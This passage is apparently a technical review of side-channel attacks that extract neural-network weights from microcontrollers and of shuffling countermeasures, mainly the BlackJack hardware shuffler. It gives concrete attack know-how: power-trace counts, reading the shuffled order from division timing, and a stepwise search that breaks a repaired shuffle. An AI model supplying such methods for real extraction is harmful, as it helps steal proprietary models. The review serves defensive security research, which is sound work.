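The networks that BlackJack protects are closer to the easy case for an attacker. The Cortex-M0+ performs one multiplication at a time, so other multiplications do not obscure the target. The networks use fixed-point numbers, which *Leaky Nets* (2021) describes as extremely popular because they suit a processor's arithmetic circuits. Fixed-point addition is exact as long as the sum fits in the register. Two neighbouring weights then give different sums for every input except zero, although the sums can still be equal if the program shortens each product before adding it. Qaiss and colleagues tested only floating-point networks and suggest that integer ones may be easier to attack.

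Depth matters for fixed-point networks too, because the loss of variation does not depend on the number format. The thesis's keyword network has only three layers, so depth should add little to the effort of an attack. Horváth and colleagues count 27 layers in MobileNet, and a full attack on a network that deep could take a lot of effort even on a low-noise chip.

Experiments on microcontrollers support this picture, though none covers a deep network. In *Double Strike*, an attack on an unprotected network with 8-bit weights on a Cortex-M4 recovered 34 of the 35 targeted weights in fewer than 50,000 traces, most of them quickly. The experiment left out the first weight of each neuron, which is harder to identify. It also assumed that the attacker already knew the weights before the targeted one, so errors could not build up as they would in a full attack.

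Collecting even 50,000 traces from a network of modest size would not take long. The keyword network's multiplications take about 13 milliseconds per run at seven cycles per MAC and 32 MHz, so the device could complete 50,000 runs in about 11 minutes, plus the time to send the inputs and store the traces.

Maji and colleagues attacked the Cortex-M0+ and two other microcontrollers. According to *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021), they recovered floating-point, fixed-point and binary networks using only simple power and timing analysis. Their paper, *Leaky Nets*, explains that ReLU takes a different amount of time for positive and negative totals. The attacker varies an input until the timing changes, and the switching point reveals the ratio between the bias and the weight. This often does not determine the values uniquely, because different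 pairs of bias and weight can switch at the same input.

The survey by Horváth and colleagues extends beyond microcontrollers to attacks on ordinary processors, graphics processors and FPGAs, which are chips with reconfigurable circuits. Most of the attacks on weights targeted FPGAs. The best attacks recovered the one-bit weights of binary networks with up to 100% accuracy, but errors increased for weights with more bits. Most of the weight attacks were demonstrated on a single 3 × 3 block of a convolutional layer, or nine weights.

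An attack can need many traces even when the network uses integer arithmetic. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021) describes an attack that took 100,000 traces to recover nine integer weights from an FPGA with a grid of multipliers. The multipliers worked in parallel, and *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* found that the correlation for the correct guess falls as more units run at once.

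### What a practice device changes

To learn how their chip leaks, Fillo and colleagues first found the five samples in their practice traces that depended most strongly on the product of the first weight and its input. They grouped the traces by the product's Hamming weight and calculated each group's average power at those samples. Each group's averages and the typical scatter around them form its template. During the attack, each guess for the weight places every trace in a group, and the best guess is the one for which the matching templates make the measurements most likely.

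A 32-bit weight has more than 4 billion possible values, too many to test easily one by one, so Fillo and colleagues narrowed the search in stages. They first tested 40,001 evenly spaced values between −2 and 2, using only the most significant bits of each product. They then searched the six best regions in finer steps. Finally, they compared 22,550 exact 32-bit candidates using all the bits.

The hardest candidates to eliminate were values such as half or a quarter of the true weight, which differ from it only in the exponent. In one series, with a true weight of 1.43, it took 446 traces to rule these out but only seven to rule out the 1,024 closest neighbours. Qaiss and colleagues had predicted that noise would make this exponent ambiguity a serious problem for the first weight of a neuron, but the templates resolved it with a few hundred traces.

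However, the attack recovered only the first of the network's 67 weights, before any products had accumulated in the running sum. The experiment therefore did not test the effects of rounding in long sums or the loss of variation in deeper layers. Profiling would not remove either problem.

Profiling helps most when a chip's power consumption does not follow the Hamming weight. Jap and colleagues simulated a device in which some bits of a value affected the power much more than others. An attacker who assumed the Hamming weight recovered a copy of GoogLeNet with 0.10% accuracy, while one who had measured each bit's effect recovered a copy with 59.29%. They consider such extreme cases rare. On the Cortex-M4 that Fillo and colleagues used, average power changed almost in proportion to the Hamming weight, so an attacker without a practice device could probably have assumed the Hamming weight.

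## How is the order shuffled in software, and how can that give it away?

All of these attacks depend on knowing which weight the chip is handling at each point in the trace. A program can hide this by drawing a new random order for its multiplications before each run. Software shuffling needs no new circuit, so it works on chips that are already on the market. But the chip has to compute the random order while the attacker is measuring, and this computation leaks information too.

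### Which operations can change places

Two operations can run in either order if neither needs the other's result. The neurons in a layer can therefore be computed in any order, because each uses only the outputs of the previous layer. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey et al., 2021) points out that the products within a neuron can also be computed in any order, because their sum stays the same. The layers still have to run in sequence, and each activation function has to wait for the complete sum.

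In the first layer of the keyword network, the program can compute the 144 neurons in any order, and the 250 products within each neuron in any order. Cryptographers first used shuffling to protect AES, which has only 16 independent table lookups per round. However, the shuffled program still finishes one neuron before it starts the next, so it does not shuffle all of the layer's 36,000 MACs together.

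A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights called a filter across an image. Its six loops run over the input channels, the output channels, the rows and columns of the image, and the rows and columns of the filter. Ganesan and colleagues shuffle all but the two filter loops. They also shuffle the rows, columns and channels of pooling layers, which shrink an image by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. Some of these loops are very short. The first layer of their activity-recognition network has only one input channel, so shuffling that loop has no effect.

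### What happens to the sums

In fixed-point arithmetic, shuffling leaves the output exactly the same unless the program rounds the running sum after every step or caps it at a maximum value. Even if the sum briefly overflows its register, it wraps around, and the final total is still correct as long as it fits in the register. Ganesan and colleagues state that shuffling does not affect accuracy, which is correct for the 16-bit fixed-point networks they tested.

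They add that their method also suits floating-point networks, but there the output can change slightly because rounding depends on the order of addition. In 16-bit arithmetic, adding 0.003 to 8 twice still gives 8, because each result is rounded back to 8. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, which is enough to raise the total to about 8.0078. With 32-bit numbers the differences are far smaller and should rarely change a classification, but the same input may give slightly different outputs in different runs.

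Shuffling changes the running sums that lead to the total, even in fixed-point arithmetic. If a neuron's products are 5, 2 and −4, the running sums in that order are 5, 7 and 3. If −4 moves to the front, they are −4, 1 and 3. An attacker who targets a running sum must therefore know which products the chip has already added, as well as the weights behind them. Halfway through a neuron with 20 inputs, the chip could have added any of 184,756 sets of ten products.

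Only the last sum is the same in every order. *PermuteV* (2025), a paper on a processor that shuffles, concludes that an attacker who already knows all but one of a neuron's weights should always be able to recover the remaining one. An attacker who starts with no weights has to recover the others first, and shuffling makes that difficult.

### Random start index and full permutation

The simplest way to shuffle is to choose a random starting point and continue in the usual order, returning to the beginning after the last item. Veyrat-Charvillon, Medwed and colleagues (2012), in *Shuffling Against Side-Channel Attacks*, call this a random start index. With four products, numbered 0 to 3, it allows four orders: 0123, 1230, 2301 and 3012. A full permutation allows any order, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possibilities. For a neuron with 250 inputs, a random start index gives 250 orders, while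 the number of full permutations has 493 digits.

A random start index is popular because it needs only one random number and almost no extra work. *Variety of Scalable Shuffling Countermeasures* describes several extensions of it that a designer can adjust to the time, memory and random bits available. For neural networks, researchers have mostly proposed software meant to produce full permutations.

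### The Fisher–Yates algorithm

The standard way to draw a full permutation is the Fisher–Yates algorithm. It begins with a list of the numbers 0 to N − 1 and works backwards, swapping each item with a randomly chosen item at or before its position:

```
for i = N − 1 down to 1:
    r = a random whole number
    j = the remainder of r ÷ (i + 1)
    swap list[i] and list[j]
```

With four items, the list begins as 0, 1, 2, 3. If the random numbers are 13, 10 and 6, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

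| i | r | j | Positions swapped | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 1 (13 ÷ 4 leaves 1) | 3 and 1 | 0, 3, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 (10 ÷ 3 leaves 1) | 2 and 1 | 0, 2, 3, 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 (6 ÷ 2 leaves 0) | 1 and 0 | 2, 0, 3, 1 |

The program then computes the products in the order 2, 0, 3, 1. The shuffle's first step has four possible outcomes, the second three and the third two, so all 24 orders can occur.

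The algorithm needs a number between 0 and i, but a random number generator that produces a fixed number of bits has a range whose size is a power of two. Taking the remainder brings r into the required range, but the result is slightly uneven. If a program uses ten random bits to choose among 1,000 items, the first 24 items are twice as likely as the others, because 1,024 is 24 more than 1,000. Using more random bits makes this bias negligible. A program can also remove it by discarding the surplus values and drawing again, but then the running time varies, and Dubey and colleagues warn that an attacker might exploit this. They left the 784 inputs of their network in a fixed order partly for this reason.

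Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues avoided taking a remainder when they shuffled the 16 lookups of AES. They drew j from all 16 positions in every step, which takes exactly four random bits. This makes some orders slightly more likely than others, but they found that the effect was smaller than that of even a minor power leak about the order. Their program shuffled 16 items in 362 clock cycles on an 8-bit chip. The method requires the list's length to be a power of two. Many neural-network layers meet this requirement, such as those with 128 or 1,024 inputs, but the keyword network's layers have 250 and 144 inputs and do not.

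### The first software versions and their cost

Nozaki and Yoshikawa proposed software shuffling for neural networks in 2021. Puškáč and colleagues report that this method shuffled the products within each neuron and drastically lowered the success rate of attacks. In *Counteract Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks by Shuffling* (2022), Brosch, Probst and Sigl also shuffled the neurons. They tested their program with electromagnetic measurements on a Cortex-M4 and concluded that an attack on a commonly used network would no longer be feasible in a reasonable time. Both teams used the Fisher–Yates algorithm, as did Wu, Wu and colleagues more recently in *Cracking the AI Nut*.

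Brosch and colleagues described the computational cost as low. Ganesan and colleagues report it as 18%, for a network with layers of only 15, 10 and 10 neurons. When they simulated software shuffling on a Cortex-M0+ for seven larger networks, it increased the running time by 101% on average. The keyword network took 59% longer. The lowest figure was 40%, for a small convolutional network that recognises digits, and the highest was 271%, for the activity-recognition network. (Ganesan's thesis in one place turns this into 271 times, which is evidently a slip.)

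Ganesan and colleagues attribute the difference from 18% to the size of the networks. The chip probably also matters, since the Cortex-M4 has a division instruction and can compute a remainder in a few cycles. On the M0+, the two shuffling steps in their example trace take 46 and 66 samples, apparently one per clock cycle, whereas a MAC takes about seven cycles.

The program behind the 101% figure probably shuffled less often than the paper's pseudocode does. The pseudocode draws a new order of products for every neuron, so a fully connected layer needs about as many swaps as MACs. At roughly 50 cycles per swap, shuffling that often should have made the program run several times longer.

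Shuffling also slows the program after the order is drawn, because for each MAC the program has to look up the next item in the shuffled list before it can find the right weight and input. Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues found that this double lookup greatly slowed AES, contributing to an increase from 2,739 to 30,202 cycles. They reduced the total to 6,934 by giving each operation its own block of code and jumping between the blocks in random order. That is practical for 16 lookups but not for thousands of MACs. The double lookup slows neural-network programs less, because they have to fetch every weight from memory anyway.

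Some algorithms need less computation than Fisher–Yates. The Korean paper *부채널 분석을 이용한 DNN 기반 MNIST 분류기 가중치 복구 공격* ("Weight recovery attack on a DNN-based MNIST classifier using side-channel analysis") introduces Node-CUT, which reduces the extra computation by more than a third.

### How division reveals the order

Ganesan and colleagues found that an attacker can read the shuffled order from the remainder calculation. The Cortex-M0+ has no division circuit, so the compiler inserts a routine that does long division in binary. The routine doubles the divisor until it is nearly as large as the dividend. It then subtracts the divisor from the dividend if it fits, halves the divisor and repeats these steps until the divisor is back at its original value.

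The amount of work depends on the numbers. To divide 13 by 4, the routine doubles 4 to 8, subtracts 8 from 13 to get 5, and subtracts 4 from 5 to leave a remainder of 1. To divide 9 by 4, it also goes through two rounds but subtracts only once. Dividing 3 by 4 takes a single round with no subtraction. Ganesan and colleagues timed the routine for numbers up to 16,383 and found this pattern. It took about equally long whenever the dividend was smaller than the divisor, and longer the more the dividend exceeded it. (The pseudocode they print always doubles the divisor up to the top of a 32-bit register, which does not fit these measurements.)

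Many pairs of numbers take the same time to divide but can still be told apart by their power use. For example, dividing 100 by any number from 8 to 15 takes the same number of cycles, yet the eight power traces visibly differ.

To read the order from a trace, the attacker first measures how long each division took. The code before and after the division always takes the same time, so the attacker only has to find where the familiar pattern of the swap begins. In the example trace, the first division lasts 21 samples and the second 41.

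The attacker also knows every divisor, because i + 1 counts down from N to 2, and the attacker can find N by counting the multiplications in the trace. The only remaining unknown is the random number r, which Ganesan and colleagues trained decision trees to identify. A decision tree classifies data through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the power at a certain sample exceeds a certain value. They trained a separate tree for each combination of divisor and duration, which left relatively few candidates for each tree. The trees identified r correctly every time, from a single trace.

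One trace is enough because a division lasts dozens of cycles and gives the classifier many measurements, whereas multiplying a weight takes only one cycle. The attacker calculates j from r and the divisor, then repeats the swaps. In the four-item example, an attacker who reads 13, 10 and 6 from the trace can reconstruct the order 2, 0, 3, 1. The attacker does this for every run, cuts each trace into slots, puts the slots back in their original order and applies CPA as if the device had never shuffled. Ganesan and colleagues conclude that software shuffling does not improve security.

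This conclusion goes somewhat further than their evidence. They report the accuracy of their classifiers, but they don't report using them to recover weights from a shuffled network. They also tested only dividends below 16,384. They write that the attack works for larger numbers too, but a program that draws 32-bit random numbers has more than 4 billion possible dividends, and identifying one exactly from a single trace would be much harder. The attacker also needs a practice chip on which to record divisions of known numbers, unlike in the basic attack on the weights.

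The attack does not need perfect classifiers. If the attacker misreads one value of j, at most three products end up in the wrong slots. CPA can tolerate a few misplaced products in each run, although it then needs some extra traces. The leak is therefore a serious problem for ordinary Fisher–Yates on this chip, even if real attacks are less precise.

### A repaired algorithm

Puškáč and colleagues changed the algorithm so that it no longer directly divides r, the number that determines the swap. They first multiply r by a secret number s, then undo this after the division with a second secret number s′. They choose the two numbers so that s × s′ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by i + 1. The device stores one pair for each step of the shuffle except the last, which only needs a choice between two positions.

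Each step of the repaired algorithm works like this:

1. Draw two random numbers, r and r′.
2. Calculate r × s + r′ × (i + 1), divide it by i + 1 and keep the remainder t.
3. Multiply t by s′ and reduce the result to its remainder for i + 1, using a method without division. This gives j.
4. Swap list[i] and list[j].

In the first step of the four-item example, i + 1 = 4 and r = 13. Suitable secret numbers are s = 3 and s′ = 3, since 3 × 3 = 9 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. If r′ is 5, the disguised number is 13 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 59, and dividing it by 4 leaves t = 3. Multiplying t by s′ gives 9, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, the same j that the ordinary algorithm found by dividing 13 by 4.

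The third step uses Blakely's method, which combines multiplication with taking the remainder. It reads t one binary digit at a time from the left. For each digit, it doubles the running result, adds s′ if the digit is 1, and then subtracts i + 1 up to twice to keep the result small. Here t is 11 in binary, so the first digit gives 3. The second gives 2 × 3 + 3 = 9, and subtracting 4 twice leaves 1.

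The repaired shuffle takes about 2.5 times as long as ordinary Fisher–Yates for 100 items and 3.4 times as long for 1,000. This adds little to the whole computation because the program shuffles only once per layer and uses that order for every neuron. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 neurons needs 10,000 MACs but only one shuffle of 100 items. At that size, the repair adds 4% to the running time of a network that uses ordinary Fisher–Yates. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, it adds 0.49%. The total overhead is between 4% and 10% compared with a network that does not shuffle.

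These percentages come from a Cortex-M4 running floating-point software, where one multiplication takes about 130 cycles. On a Cortex-M0+ with fixed-point numbers, the MACs are much faster, so the shuffle would take a larger share of the running time. If the repair adds about 100 cycles to each swap, it would lengthen the first layer of the keyword network by about a tenth. The secret numbers also take up memory, about 1 kB for 250 inputs at two bytes per number. That is a noticeable amount on a chip with 2 to 20 kB of working memory, although the numbers could be kept in flash.

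### Does the repair hold?

Puškáč and colleagues tested the repaired version with ordinary CPA, which failed to recover the weight from 50,000 traces. They did not test an attack that reads the divisions. Instead, they argue mathematically that an attacker may learn t this way but cannot use it without s′. For a neuron with 20 inputs, they count about 2⁴⁵ (35 trillion) possible combinations of the secret numbers and estimate that trying them all would take about a million years.

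This argument has a gap, because the attacker can guess the secret numbers one at a time. The first swap decides which product comes last, since the algorithm never touches that position again. With 20 inputs, the secret number for this swap has only eight possible values. The device uses the same secret numbers in every run, so the attacker can try each value, work out which product that value would put last in each trace, and check which value produces a clear correlation. Working backwards through the slots in this way takes 126 trials in total, instead of 35 trillion.

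Multiplying zero also always gives zero, so whenever t is 0, j is 0 too, and the attacker knows which product comes last in those runs. Drawing new secret numbers for each run would prevent the step-by-step search, but it would take extra time, and j would still be 0 whenever t is 0. The practical risk depends on whether an attacker can read t from the trace, which no one has tested on the repaired algorithm. The Cortex-M4's division instruction takes only a few cycles, so it should reveal much less than the M0+'s software routine.

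A simpler fix would be to avoid division. A program can multiply a 16-bit random number by i + 1 and drop the last 16 bits, which leaves a number from 0 to i. With a random number of 50,000 and i + 1 = 4, the product is 200,000, and dropping 16 bits (dividing by 65,536 and rounding down) leaves 3. The bias is as small as with the remainder. On the Cortex-M0+, this takes one multiplication and one shift, both of which always take the same time. The multiplication would still leak some information through its power use, but a single trace would contain far fewer measurements of it than of a long division. Neither Ganesan and colleagues nor Puškáč and colleagues tested this approach.

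### Is hardware necessary?

The leak in the division attack comes from one routine that software can avoid, so the attack does not support Ganesan and colleagues' conclusion that secure shuffling requires new hardware. Software is also the only option for microcontrollers already on the market, as Puškáč and colleagues point out, because a shuffling circuit has to be part of the chip's design.

Other arguments for hardware are stronger. Even without division, a program keeps the shuffled list in memory and reads it over the bus, which Ganesan and colleagues consider the main source of leakage. Hardware is also much faster. In their simulations, BlackJack increased running time by 0.56% on average while drawing a new order of products for every neuron. The repaired software's slowdown is acceptable largely because all neurons in a layer share one order, so an attacker who discovers the order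 for one neuron knows it for the whole layer.

Some attacks work without finding the order of any run. In *Beyond TVLA*, Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026) attacked a 784-input neuron shuffled with the repaired algorithm on a Cortex-M4. With up to 50,000 traces, they recovered the exponent of one 32-bit weight, which gives its approximate size. Moving the shuffle into hardware would not necessarily have stopped this attack.

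## How does a hardware unit produce a new order for each run?

BlackJack sits inside the processor, beside circuits such as the multiplier. Before each multiplication, the program requests a random index from BlackJack and uses the weight at that index. By the end of a neuron, the program has received every index exactly once. The complete order is never stored as a list, so the program doesn't have to generate one beforehand or look it up in memory.

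### What the circuit has to avoid

To keep the index off the leaky memory bus, Ganesan and colleagues send it straight from the shuffling circuit to a register, one of the few storage cells that hold the numbers the processor is working on. But the processor fetches the weight by sending an address over the bus, and that address depends on the index, so the bus still carries some information about the order.

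A dedicated store for the list, wired directly to the processor, would take up too much of the chip. BlackJack supports loops of up to 16,384 steps, nested four deep. Ganesan and colleagues used CACTI, a tool that estimates the physical size of memories, to calculate that full lists for four such loops would enlarge the chip by 61%. At 14 bits per index, those lists would fill about 115 kB, several times the working memory of an STM32L0.

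The circuit also has to choose an index without dividing, because division leaked the order in software. This is easy only when the number of options is a power of two. BlackJack therefore sorts the indices into a fixed number of groups, always a power of two, and uses the random bits to choose a group rather than an index directly.

### Bins and counters

Ganesan and colleagues call these groups bins. Each bin is a block of consecutive indices. BlackJack chooses bins at random but always takes the indices within a bin in ascending order.

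Each bin has a current-count register, which holds the next index the bin will supply, and a maximum-count register, which holds its last index. If a neuron's ten weights are split into two bins, bin 0 covers indices 0 to 4 and bin 1 covers 5 to 9. The current counts start at 0 and 5, and the maximum counts are 4 and 9.

For each slot, a true random number generator (TRNG), a circuit that draws random bits from physical noise, picks a bin. BlackJack outputs that bin's current count, then compares it with the maximum. If the bin has indices left, the count goes up by one. Otherwise the circuit closes the bin. With the random bits 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, a run looks like this:

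| Slot | Random bit | Index supplied | Next in bin 0 | Next in bin 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 7 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| 8 | 1 | 9 | 3 | closed |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 4 | closed |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | closed | closed |

In the ninth slot, the random bit selects bin 1, which is empty. When the TRNG picks an empty bin, a circuit called a round-robin arbiter substitutes the nearest one that still has indices. The arbiter stores one bit per bin to record whether any indices remain. Here it substitutes bin 0, which supplies index 3.

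BlackJack's arbiter always picks an open bin within one clock cycle. Drawing random numbers until one pointed to an open bin would take 16 draws on average when only one of 16 bins was still open. The number of draws would also vary from slot to slot, so the processor would sometimes have to wait, and an attacker could use the length of the wait to infer how many bins were still open. The arbiter's drawback is that an open bin next to closed ones is also chosen when the random number points to them, which makes some orders more likely than others.

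Ganesan took the later name, FARO, from a card trick in which the dealer cuts the deck in half and interleaves the halves. The hardware's method is closer to an ordinary riffle shuffle, because the two halves alternate strictly in a perfect faro shuffle. In a riffle, the cards in each half stay in order, and the next card comes from either half at random.

### How many orders are possible

Because every bin supplies its indices in ascending order, the sequence of bins completely determines the order of the weights. Ten weights have 10! = 3,628,800 arrangements in total. The five weights of bin 0 could fill their five slots in 5! = 120 ways, of which only one is ascending, so BlackJack can produce at most one in 120 of these arrangements. The same restriction on bin 1 divides the number by 120 again:

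10! / (5! × 5!) = 3,628,800 / 14,400 = 252

In general, when N indices fill k bins of a = N/k indices each, the number of possible orders is

P = N! / (a!)ᵏ

With four weights in two bins, the formula gives 4!/(2! × 2!) = 6 orders: 0123, 0213, 0231, 2013, 2031 and 2301. A random start index allows four orders, and a full permutation allows 24. BlackJack can never produce 1023, for instance, because 0 always comes before 1.

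At the extremes, a single bin gives one order, the same as no shuffling, and one bin per index gives all N! orders. When k does not divide N, Ganesan and colleagues round a up to the next whole number and leave the remaining b = N − (k − 1)a indices to the last bin:

P = N! / [(a!)ᵏ⁻¹ × b!]

They settled on 16 bins as a compromise between security and area. For a neuron in the first layer of the keyword network, with 250 inputs, this means 15 bins of 16 indices and a last bin of 10. The number of orders grows with the number of bins as follows, by their formula:

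| Bins | Registers for one loop | Digits in the number of orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 74 |
| 4 | 8 | 147 |
| 8 | 16 | 218 |
| 16 | 32 | 287 |
| 32 | 64 | 350 |
| 250 (full permutation) | 500 | 493 |

Each doubling of the registers adds around 70 digits to the number of possible orders. Even with two bins, no attacker could try every order, although an attacker may not need to.

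The rule for the last bin gives a negative size for some loop lengths. With 16 bins and 20 neurons, rounding up gives bins of two, which leaves 20 − 15 × 2 = −10 indices for the last bin. The sensible arrangement is ten bins of two and six empty bins. A layer of ten neurons would need ten bins of one and six empty bins, which would give it a full permutation. The test networks include layers of both sizes and a loop of 179 steps, for which the rule gives the last bin −1 indices.

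Ganesan and colleagues do not explain how the circuit handles empty bins. The two registers cannot represent an empty bin, since a bin whose current count equals its maximum still has one index to supply. The program would have to close the empty bins in the arbiter before the loop starts. Without this small addition, BlackJack would supply some indices twice or supply indices that do not exist.

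### Where the random bits come from

Choosing among 16 bins takes four random bits. BlackJack needs three clock cycles to produce an index, and Ganesan and colleagues assume a 24 MHz clock, so the TRNG must be able to deliver

24 million × 4 / 3 = 32 million bits per second

They rely on a generator that exists as a working chip. *A 65-nm CMOS … True-Random-Number Generator* (Pamula, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes a circuit of 0.01 square millimetres that produces up to 86 million bits per second. Its randomness comes from a small amplifier that settles on either 0 or 1. A correction circuit balances the amplifier so finely that electrical noise largely determines the result.

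The balance is never perfect, and Pamula and colleagues note that a bias of only 0.5% is enough to fail the standard tests of randomness. They remove the bias with an extended version of John von Neumann's method. The basic method takes bits in pairs, outputs 0 for 01 and 1 for 10, and discards 00 and 11. If the source produces a 1 with a probability of 60%, the pairs 01 and 10 each have a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The extended version discards fewer bits.

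This method works only if each bit is independent of the ones before it, but in real circuits each bit depends slightly on earlier bits. The generator therefore uses the previous four bits, which have 16 possible values, to assign each new bit to one of 16 separate correction channels. All bits in a channel follow the same four-bit sequence, so those four bits affect them all equally. The output passed the tests at −20 °C and at 100 °C.

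The generator reaches 86 million bits per second at 1.05 volts, but it uses the least energy per bit at 0.53 volts, where it produces only 5.76 million bits per second. BlackJack would have to run it at a higher voltage to reach the stated 32 million. However, that is a peak rate. If the program requests an index every seven cycles, BlackJack uses about 14 million bits per second on average, and a small buffer could cover the difference between the average and peak rates.

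### Nested loops and the changed program

The bins and counters described so far shuffle one loop. Each of a layer's nested loops needs its own counters, because the outer loop's position must be kept while the inner loop runs. BlackJack therefore contains four copies of the circuit, called banks. A fully connected layer uses two banks, max pooling uses three, and a convolutional layer uses all four.

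The program changes very little. A fully connected layer with M neurons and N weights per neuron looks like this:

```
fill bank 0 for M indices
fill bank 1 for N indices
repeat M times:
    i = next index from bank 0
    repeat N times:
        j = next index from bank 1
        sum[i] = sum[i] + input[j] × weight[i][j]
    output[i] = f(sum[i] + bias[i])
```

The loops still count their steps as usual, but the program uses i and j from BlackJack to find the neuron, the input and the weight. For convolutional layers, the code in Ganesan's thesis requests a new column index in the fourth loop, then runs the two filter loops in their normal order. With a 3 × 3 filter, each column index is used for nine MACs.

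Ganesan and colleagues do not describe what resets the counters between neurons. As written, this program fills bank 1 once, before the layer begins, and they confirm that each bank needs filling only once per layer. But after the first neuron every bin in bank 1 has run out, and the second neuron needs all N indices again.

The hardware could do this with little overhead because each bin begins just after the previous one ends, so the circuit can recover every starting value from the maximum-count registers. If the program did it instead, it would have to reload 16 registers for each neuron. At one cycle per register, that would add 16 cycles, or 0.9%, for a neuron whose 250 MACs take about 1,750 cycles.

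### Two new instructions

The program controls BlackJack through two instructions added to the Cortex-M0+. SHFL_LD loads a 10-bit value into one of BlackJack's registers, specified by its bank, its set (current or maximum counts) and its number within that set. SHFL_GNI fetches the next index from a specified bank into a specified processor register.

The SHFL_LD instruction contains the value itself rather than the name of a register that holds it, so the developer must fix the start and end of each bin when compiling the program. This works for a network whose layer sizes never change. Filling a bank takes the same number of instructions for a layer of any size.

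The proposed instruction format does not suit the Cortex-M0+, though. Both instructions are 32 bits long and begin with a condition code, a field from Arm's older instruction set. The processor runs only Thumb code, a more compact set made up mostly of 16-bit instructions (ARM, 2012). Thumb has room for new instructions, so a chip maker could encode the two instructions differently.

Whether SHFL_GNI is a 16-bit or a 32-bit instruction would affect its speed. The manual lists six 32-bit instructions for this processor, and each takes three cycles. One of them, MRS, copies a special register into an ordinary one, much as SHFL_GNI does. Ganesan and colleagues assume that SHFL_GNI takes one cycle. A 16-bit version would make that more plausible, and it would be easy to fit because the instruction needs only two bits for the bank and four for the register.

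The 10-bit values cause another difficulty because a 10-bit register can't hold a number above 1,023. In the ten-weight example, each current-count register starts at the first index of its bin, and BlackJack outputs the register's content. The largest loop in the test networks has 5,760 steps, so the last of its 16 bins starts at index 5,400.

Ganesan and colleagues reason that 16 registers, each counting through 1,024 values, can handle 16,384 steps. This is true if each register counts from zero and another circuit adds the bin's starting point, but they don't describe such a circuit. Three of their seven test networks have loops of more than 1,024 steps and would need either that circuit or wider registers. The keyword network would work as described.

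### Why the processor does not have to wait

BlackJack takes three cycles to work out an index, but each bank does this in advance and stores the result in a separate register. When the program reads that register, the bank immediately starts on the next index while the processor carries out the multiplication.

Ganesan and colleagues count seven cycles between two requests in the inner loop. This fits the cycle counts in the ARM manual: one to calculate the weight's position, two each to load the input and the weight, and one each for the multiplication and the addition. Counting the steps and jumping back to the start of the loop add a few more, unless the compiler removes these operations. BlackJack therefore has at least four cycles to spare, and more on chips with the smaller 32-cycle multiplier.

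The first index of a loop needs no special treatment, because bank 0 starts selecting it as soon as the program has filled that bank and finishes while the program is still filling bank 1.

### Area and power

Ganesan and colleagues described BlackJack in Verilog, a language for designing circuits, but did not build a chip. They used commercial design software to estimate its size and power for a 65-nanometre manufacturing process, which is old by the standards of phone or computer chips but typical of cheap microcontrollers. They estimated that BlackJack could run at up to 258 MHz, about ten times the speed of the processor, so it would not force the chip to slow down.

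| | Shuffling circuit | TRNG | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra area | 2.2% | 0.26% | 2.46% |
| Extra power | 2.22% | 1.06% | 3.28% |

BlackJack is small mainly because it stores counters instead of lists. Its four banks of 32 10-bit registers hold 1,280 bits, or 160 bytes, compared with 115 kB for complete lists. Widening the registers to 14 bits, enough for the longest supported loop, would make them 40% larger. Even if the whole shuffling circuit also grew by 40%, the total extra area would be about 3.3%.

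The area percentage is relative to a complete chip, not the processor alone. BlackJack is a substantial addition compared with the processor core, because its registers hold about three times as many bits as the 13 general-purpose registers of the Cortex-M0+. For a manufacturer, the complete chip is the more relevant comparison, because its size largely determines the cost.

The 3.28% power figure is less reliable, because Ganesan and colleagues compared BlackJack's power with that of commercial STM32L0 chips but its area with that of a research chip. The research chip uses only 11.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per clock cycle. The TRNG uses 2.58 picojoules per bit at its most efficient setting, and BlackJack needs four bits for each index. At one index every seven cycles, that comes to about 1.5 picojoules per cycle, or 13% of what the research chip uses. Shuffling would therefore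 increase the power use of a wearable with a very low-power processor by a larger percentage than the 3.28% suggests.

### Running time

To measure speed, Ganesan and colleagues ran seven networks in Thumbulator, a simulator that counts the clock cycles of the Cortex-M0+. Four of their results show the range:

| Network | Main type of layer | Slowdown with software shuffling | Slowdown with BlackJack |
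|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken keywords | Fully connected | 59.10% | 1.12% |
| Heart signals | Fully connected | 75.06% | 1.17% |
| Hand gestures | Convolutional | 100.06% | 0.14% |
| Activity recognition | One convolutional layer, then fully connected | 271.36% | 0.21% |
| Reported average of all seven | | 101.15% | 0.56% |

The reported average for BlackJack is slightly wrong, because the seven individual figures average 0.65%. The error makes no practical difference.

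Ganesan and colleagues explain that BlackJack slows convolutional networks less because each index covers several multiplications. This explanation fits the gesture network, whose filters have 9 or 25 weights per channel, but not the activity network. Judging by its layer sizes, about nine tenths of the activity network's MACs are in fully connected layers, so its slowdown should be close to the 1.1% or 1.2% of the keyword and heart networks, not 0.21%.

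The reported slowdown for fully connected networks, 1.12% to 1.17%, is lower than the added cycles would suggest. BlackJack adds at least one cycle to every MAC, so if a MAC takes seven cycles, the program should slow by at least about 14%. The reported slowdown implies that each MAC took 85 to 90 cycles in the simulation. The slower multiplier would account for only 31 of the extra cycles, and Ganesan and colleagues do not comment on the discrepancy.

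MACs of that length would also explain why software shuffling appeared to add so little run time. A slowdown of 59% to 75% on MACs of 85 to 90 cycles is 53 to 64 extra cycles per MAC, close to the duration of one swap in the measured trace. The simulated program therefore probably drew a new order for every neuron, as the pseudocode specifies, rather than shuffling less often.

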